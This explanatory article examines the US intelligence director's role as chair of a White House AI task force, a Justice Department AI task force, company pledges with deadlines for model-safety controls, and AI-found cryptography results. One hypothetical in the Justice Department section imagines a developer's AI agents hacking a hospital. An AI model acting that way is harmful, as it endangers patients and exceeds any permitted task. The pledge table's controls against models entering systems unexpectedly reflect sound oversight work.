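The DNI's work normally concerns foreign threats and includes yearly assessments of China's AI. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Clayton, as chair of the Force, also leads broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy.

The National Security Act of 1947, as Congress amended it in 2004, defines national intelligence broadly, to include information gathered inside the United States about threats to the country. Clayton could therefore give the President intelligence on a plot to steal model weights from a California company as part of his ordinary work. But the duties the Act lists for the DNI do not include making policy for a domestic industry, such as recommending how the government should regulate that company.

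The Act does not forbid the second job either. It bars the DNI from also running the CIA or another intelligence agency, but has no such rule about a presidential task force. Congress did try to keep some distance between the DNI and the White House by rejecting the September 11 commission's proposal to put the new director in the Executive Office of the President. The Act prohibits locating the DNI there, and says intelligence should be objective and "independent of political considerations". The rule on location now does less to protect that independence, because Clayton can keep his office outside the White House and still spend much of his week on the President's AI policy.

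The new role does not loosen the limits on collecting information about Americans. If OpenAI gave the Force its test logs, Clayton could read them as the Force's chair. An intelligence agency that wanted to keep and use the same logs would still need to follow procedures approved by the Attorney General.

### Arguments for and against

In his post, Trump presented the Force as a coordinator, with the task of organising the federal effort and the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious groups and others. As intelligence director, Clayton also has an advantage over a Commerce Secretary, because he can see both secret intelligence and what the companies tell the Force. In May, months before the Force existed, Representative Jim Himes made a related argument for giving the NSA early access to models, though he wanted Commerce involved too.

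As DNI, Clayton may also declassify or downgrade information about intelligence sources and methods under the 2009 classification order, after consulting the agency it came from. If the NSA learned that a foreign service had recruited an engineer at an AI company, Clayton could approve a version of this information for the company's executives, whom he meets as chair. A CAISI official in the same position would have to ask the NSA and wait for its decision.

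But the law also makes the DNI responsible for protecting sources and methods, which gives Clayton a strong reason to withhold information. Companies may also be more cautious with him because he holds both jobs. A developer that reports a failed test to the Force is telling someone who will help recommend how to regulate developers and who also sets the intelligence agencies' priorities. The law firm Ropes & Gray raised a similar concern about the June order, warning that foreign developers might face trouble at home for submitting models to an American intelligence agency. Commerce officials had already resisted a proposal to put an AI evaluation center inside the intelligence community.

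Combining the two roles could also affect the intelligence. Suppose Clayton recommends light regulation because China is close behind, and ODNI's analysts then find that China has fallen back. Their finding would undercut their own director's policy. They might still report it, but they would have a new reason to hesitate.

The Force's mandate leans towards promoting AI. In his post, Trump asks it to ensure that America "continues to lead the World" in AI and to protect the interests of all Americans, the Hindustan Times reported. He had repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax". The United States once had the Atomic Energy Commission both promote and regulate nuclear power. Critics accused the commission of neglecting safety, and in 1974 Congress split it up and created a separate regulator. The comparison is imperfect because the Force is not a regulator, but the Force does have to recommend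 how much regulation there should be. RedState, which is sympathetic to Trump, also describes the two aims as a balancing act for Clayton.

### The Justice Department's task force

The Justice Department created its own Super Intelligence Task Force in a memo dated 13 October and announced it on 5 November. The Associate Attorney General and an Associate Deputy Attorney General lead it, and its members include the FBI and the department's National Security Division. The memo makes the task force the department's main point of contact with Clayton's Force, but National Law Review (2026) does not describe it as reporting to him.

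Its five other tasks are to organise the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI, keep offices' work from conflicting, recommend enforcement priorities, absorb an AI task force from January 2026, and write guidance on prosecuting crimes that involve AI. The guidance is to include advice on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", so promoting innovation is also part of this body's mandate.

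When the Justice Department's task force asks, prosecutors and other officials should notify it before they open an investigation involving AI, and again before they file charges or settle. National Law Review sees no separate approval requirement but expects the notices to slow investigations. The notices could also create a way to influence investigations. If FBI agents wanted to investigate a developer whose AI agents had hacked a hospital, the task force could learn of the case before the investigation opened. Clayton's Force might be negotiating with the same developer at the time. The listed tasks neither require the task force to warn the Force nor prohibit it from doing so.

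### The first dates for the White House accord

The Force's most concrete work so far concerns the White House accord, the voluntary promises that six technology companies signed on 29 September. Clayton told CNBC in October that the Force had set out a "protocol and path" for carrying them out. On 3 December, members of the Force met representatives of SpaceX (the owner of xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic and agreed these dates, which CNA (2026) reported from a White House statement:

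| Date | What the companies are to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls, including controls to stop models getting into computer systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

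The accord is easier to check because it sets dates, such as New Year for having an auditor. The audits would still not be comparable, since a company with weak internal standards could satisfy its auditor more easily than one with strict standards.

The timetable also leaves the Force with little evidence, because the board committees may meet as late as the day before its 120 days run out. Clayton could report that the companies had hired auditors, but probably not whether self-policing had worked. He would have better evidence if he took a few more months and asked for the auditors' first findings.

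### What AI companies found in cryptography

The White House statement on the meeting also addressed encryption, saying that the Force's members and the companies repeated the government's view that recent discoveries by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". This repetition is not independent support, because the government had reached that view in consultation with AI companies.

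Encryption relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. RSA, an older method that still protects many websites, depends on the difficulty of splitting a huge number into its prime factors. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different problem and uses shorter keys. A large enough quantum computer could solve both problems, so in 2024 NIST published standards for "post-quantum" methods that should resist such a machine. Two of them, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, are based on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

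AI models had already found errors in the way programmers turned such methods into software. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported flaws in the underlying mathematics. Claude Mythos Preview had helped the company's researchers weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method, and find a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for bulk data. Full AES scrambles data in 10 to 14 rounds, and cryptographers often attack versions with fewer rounds to gauge its safety margin. Neither result affected a system in use.

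A larger result leaked in November. Anthropic had presented it at an invitation-only meeting of cryptographers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to *Anthropic’s AI Finds Crack in Quantum-Proof Encryption Standards*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. Rumours spread that an AI company had broken RSA. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers based on work by an internal research version of Claude, none of which showed a break of RSA. One describes a new way for a quantum computer to attack ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Martin (2026) reported in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the results in the other three support the security of lattice methods.

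The Cryptography Incident Review Group, an outside panel that saw the work before publication, estimated that the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations even against the lowest security level of the new standards. That is far slower than guessing the 256-bit secret key that ML-KEM produces, which would take at most 2²⁵⁶ tries. This is why Christopher Peikert, a panel member from the University of Michigan, could say that Anthropic had found no improved attack on the adopted standards, as Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reports, citing Fortune.

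The worry is that someone will build on the idea. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use structured lattices, whose repeating pattern keeps the keys short but gives an attacker something to exploit. The panel expects researchers to make the attack more efficient but does not know whether it will ever be practical. It found no improvement in quantum attacks on less structured lattices, and advised organisations to keep moving to post-quantum encryption and to combine methods based on different mathematics.

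### The findings that nobody has published

On 2 December, two days after Anthropic's papers came out, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director published a joint statement on the NSA website. They wrote that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "the security of some cryptography currently in use", and gave the assessment the Force's members would repeat the next day. They did not identify the affected methods or set a timetable, as The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) points out.

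Many readers assumed that the agencies meant Anthropic's lattice result. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) described this as unclear, since the NSA referred to several companies and left the lattice standards unchanged in its guidance. According to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a US official then told the Wall Street Journal that the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery, but would not name the companies. On that account, the public has not seen the finding that worries the government.

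| | Anthropic's lattice result | The undisclosed discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Finder | An internal version of Claude | More than one AI company, unnamed |
| What they affect | ML-KEM and ML-DSA, given an impossibly large quantum computer | "Some cryptography currently in use" |
| Who assessed them | An outside panel of cryptographers | Three US agencies, consulting the companies |
| Published material | Four papers with computer-checked proofs | None |

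Outside cryptographers can check much of the lattice result because Anthropic published its proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies each step of an argument. Lean can confirm that the conclusions follow from the formal statements of the results, but not that those statements match the claims in the papers. Anthropic says only AI models have compared the two. Independent mathematicians had not yet checked the proofs when the papers came out, and the panel called its assessment initial.

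Outsiders can judge the undisclosed discoveries only by the government's wording and behaviour. The phrase "immediate and widespread" rules out less than it seems to. An attack that took a month on a government's largest supercomputer to break one key could expose an ambassador's messages without being widespread, and an attack that would work on every bank in three years would not be immediate. The NSA used stronger language in its own warning, calling the discoveries together with quantum computing "a significant threat" and urging operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods.

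In the accompanying guidance, the NSA tells operators to remove several encryption methods, including some that websites, software makers and cryptocurrencies use widely. None of those methods is approved for national security systems, so this advice does not show that anyone has broken them. The NSA also suggests RSA with 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap, which would be odd advice if it thought RSA was about to be broken. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi called the warnings serious, but said in Cybernews' *No longer a drill* that the idea of broken 256-bit elliptic curves "remains a hypothesis". Other experts said in Geller's (2026) *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption.

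A deadline may partly explain the urgency. From 1 January 2027, new equipment for national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods, so the NSA had reason to press suppliers in December anyway. The deadline would not explain why Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Oracle and the internet company Cloudflare backed the guidance, in what La Nación's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* calls a rare joint statement.

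Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, went furthest, writing on X, "Yes, we were briefed on something," and calling it "a big deal". The day before, he had told Fortune that the mathematical results AI companies had announced so far did not compromise modern encryption, and that any result that did would need to be shared carefully with "critical parties" before publication. *‘This isn’t over’* (Nolan, 2026) reports both remarks. They are good evidence that a private briefing took place, but Prince gave no details that anyone could check.

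Holding the method back is reasonable if publication would let criminals use it before banks and hospitals have changed their systems. But the vagueness also hurt Bitcoin's owners, who could not tell whether the discoveries affected them. Bitcoin relies on elliptic curves to prove who owns its coins, and its price fell by as much as 14 per cent on 3 December.

The NSA's history gives outsiders reason both to trust and to doubt its word on encryption. In the 1970s it helped strengthen a government cipher called DES against an attack that academic researchers did not discover until years later. In 2014, NIST withdrew a standard for generating random numbers after press reports that the NSA had planted a weakness in it. The agency's own codebreakers could also use a new method of attack until their targets upgraded. CISA's signature on the joint statement is some reassurance, since its job is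 defence, but it is not public how much of the detail its staff saw. NIST, which wrote the standards that everyone is moving to, did not sign.

The government could let outsiders test its assessment without publishing the method. It could show the discoveries to the review group that examined Anthropic's work, if the group agreed to publish only its judgement of how serious they are. An AI company could also solve one of the public puzzles that mathematicians have built to resemble real RSA or elliptic-curve keys. Anyone can check a solution in seconds, and the company need not reveal how it found it. But publishing a solution would also show foreign codebreakers that one was within reach, so the NSA might object.
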